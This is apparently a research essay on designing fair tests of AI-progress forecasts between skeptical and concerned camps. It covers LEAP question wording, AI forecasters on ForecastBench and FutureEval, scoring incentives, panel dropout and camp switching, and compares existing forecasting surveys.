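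On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid-progress scenario. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this figure as the average expert's probability that the scenario would happen.

Suppose one panelist, Ann, is certain that exactly 23% of people will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Another, Ben, thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 23%, but Ann gives no chance to a majority choosing the rapid scenario, while Ben gives it 23%. Ben's answer also depends on how the organizers score it. If they penalize squared error, he should say 23%, but if they penalize absolute error, he should say zero, his median.

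A reader found the mistake and explained it in the comments on the launch post, using the example that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The same reader had already noticed a smaller problem, which the institute quickly agreed to fix. Someone asked to choose the best match among three scenarios would have to choose the slow one even if they expected less progress than it describes, so their choice doesn't show that they expect that scenario to come true.

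After a second reader took up the argument about shares and probabilities, the institute corrected both the report and the post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatic summary under the corrected post still describes the figure as a 23% chance. The correction also could not change the answers of people who had misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did.

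The Forecasting Research Institute had a sensible reason for the awkward wording. It wanted a question it could score, and it can count panelists' votes in 2030 but can't objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". It used a clearer version in spring 2026. According to the institute, panelists then gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This event either happens or doesn't, but it still depends on opinion and on who is left on the panel to vote.

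A small trial could catch such mistakes before a registered test begins. The organizers could show each question to a few people from both camps and ask them to explain what an answer of 30% would mean. If the explanations differ, the wording needs to change. For a question that depends on a panel's verdict, the organizers should separately ask participants what they themselves expect to happen.

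### Could AI forecasters be a neutral benchmark?

AI forecasting systems have no reputation to defend in this dispute, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

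This result depends on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute extrapolated to the present. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with an outdated human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

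Another weakness of ForecastBench is that forecasters see the market price when they answer questions taken from prediction markets, so they could do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Questions newly written by the two camps would have no market price to copy.

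Live contests provide better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. In the round before the summer contest, the organizers hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). A registered test would need the same precaution. It should also exclude forecasts made after a question has resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into them (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

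But AI forecasters that match top human forecasters on general questions can still be biased about AI. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. Suppose the skeptics and an AI forecaster both predict a benchmark score of 60%, the concerned camp predicts 85%, and the outcome is 90%. Anyone who used the AI forecast as the standard would conclude that the skeptics were right and the concerned camp was 25 points too high. Measured against the outcome, the skeptics were 30 points too low and the concerned camp was 5 points too low.

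An AI forecaster is therefore more useful as an extra competitor than as a referee. If it makes the same error as one camp, the error probably doesn't come from that camp's fears or loyalties, though the AI and the camp could both have picked it up from the same writing. Organizers should enter several systems from different developers, because AI companies have an interest in how people see AI. They should also keep using the same versions alongside newer ones. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a smaller error in the second year came from easier questions or a better model.

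Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, sets AI and expert forecasts side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It also includes expert forecasts adjusted for the experts' pessimism. A registered test could use a similar adjustment to check whether a bias is real. If a camp's forecasts were too slow in the first two years, the organizers could calculate a correction and apply it to the third year's forecasts. The correction would improve accuracy if the bias was lasting, but not if the earlier errors were bad luck. Bright Line Watch also keeps canceled questions visible, so nobody can remove an embarrassing one unnoticed. However, its AI forecasts were made between June 16 and July 27, so the later ones could draw on more news.

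AI forecasters may be less suited to filling in conditional trees, since they have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure how much the change affects the outcome. A tournament can't check conditional forecasts this way, because nobody can replay real events.

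### Incentives, dropout and changes of camp

The organizers should pay every participant according to a proper scoring rule instead of giving one large prize to the winner. Suppose 100 people all know that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. If one person instead says 100% every time, that person will have the best Brier score whenever at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. A single prize therefore rewards exaggeration, and a camp whose members are trying to win it could look biased even if their real beliefs are not.

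Participants may also care more about their camp's reputation than about the money. They might even misstate their view of the risk to join the other camp and spoil its record. The organizers can compare participants' stated views with their earlier public statements, but many good forecasters have never made any. Paying well for accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Participants who drop out are harder to deal with. If those whose forecasts went badly are the most likely to leave, their camp will seem to improve even though nobody in it has learned anything. The organizers can hold back part of the payment until the end. They should also score every forecast that participants made before leaving, since those forecasts can still resolve afterward.

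LEAP shows roughly how much attrition to expect. Its panel had 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 of the experts and 58 of the superforecasters. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds of the panel, completed both the first survey and the eighth, in spring 2026. Some of the others may have missed only one of the two.

People who change their minds create a similar problem. Suppose 60 of 100 skeptics expect slow progress and 40 expect fast progress. AI then advances quickly, and 30 of the 60 become so worried that they move to the concerned camp. The share of skeptics expecting fast progress rises from 40% to 57%, so the skeptics will probably forecast better next year, even if nobody's expectations about progress change. To avoid this, the main analysis should keep everyone in their original camp, just as medical researchers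 usually count patients in their originally assigned group. A second analysis can group people by their current views.

Such moves do happen. Between two of McCaslin and colleagues' surveys, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 1% to 4.2%, which is too high for the skeptical camp. In LEAP, 26% of those who answered both the first and eighth surveys changed their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level on a ten-level scale (15% upward and 11% downward).

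### How the current tests compare

Three sources of forecasts come closest to the protocol.

| | AI Digest survey for 2026 | LEAP, through 2028 | Forecasts due in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | AI Digest and the AI Futures Project | The Forecasting Research Institute | The institute, with ideas from both camps |
| Main comparison so far | Short against long timelines (2025 edition) | Professions | Camps, sorted by risk |
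| Repetition | Yearly | Several surveys a year | None |
| Largest gap | One side's view of what matters | No sorting by risk at the start | Very few participants |

The AI Digest survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, asks about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up people's work, but not about harm. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the previous edition as helping to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. That is reasonable, but skeptics might have asked more about unreliable products or slow adoption. All the questions were optional. If skeptics skip the subjects they know least about, their average score will look better than it should, so a fair comparison would use only questions that members of both camps answered.

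For the 2025 edition, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method. The AI Futures Project disclosed that Lifland also made forecasts but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of those roles. Anonymity removed the temptation to win publicly, but skeptics would find an outside judge more convincing. Most of the developments of 2026 are already public, so an analysis of this year's forecasts registered now could have been fitted to the results. The organizers could still register one in advance for a 2027 edition.

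LEAP has the best chance of becoming a proper test. It is due to run for two more years, and its many surveys make it less likely that one surprise will decide the result. It has also asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations and turned the most common answers into a question for the next survey. But it has not sorted panelists by their views on AI risk. A member of the institute's staff said that it usually studies risk in separate projects with specialists, but would include some risk questions in later surveys. Panelists have now given risk estimates, so the institute could use them to define the camps, publish an analysis plan, and apply it only to questions it asks from now on. This would cost little because the panel already exists.

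The forecasts due to resolve in 2030 include those from the 2022 tournament, the 2023 project and the conditional trees. The last two compared people grouped by their view of AI risk, but the 2023 project had only 11 participants on each side and the conditional trees had only 19 raters. In both, the skeptics were mostly or entirely superforecasters and the concerned participants were specialists, so neither study can separate the effect of someone's view of AI risk from the effect of their training.

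These small groups can still provide a test that no benchmark survey offers, because their members recorded how they would respond to the answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to them in 2030 to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. If a skeptic said they would double their estimate after a particular warning but doesn't when it comes, something other than the stated evidence may be influencing the estimate. The same would be true of a concerned expert who said they would become less worried and didn't.

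A larger group could join them. In August 2024 the institute used Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to open the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators and a set of conditional questions to the public. People's answers to the extinction question suggest which camp they belong to. The first indicators resolve in 2030.
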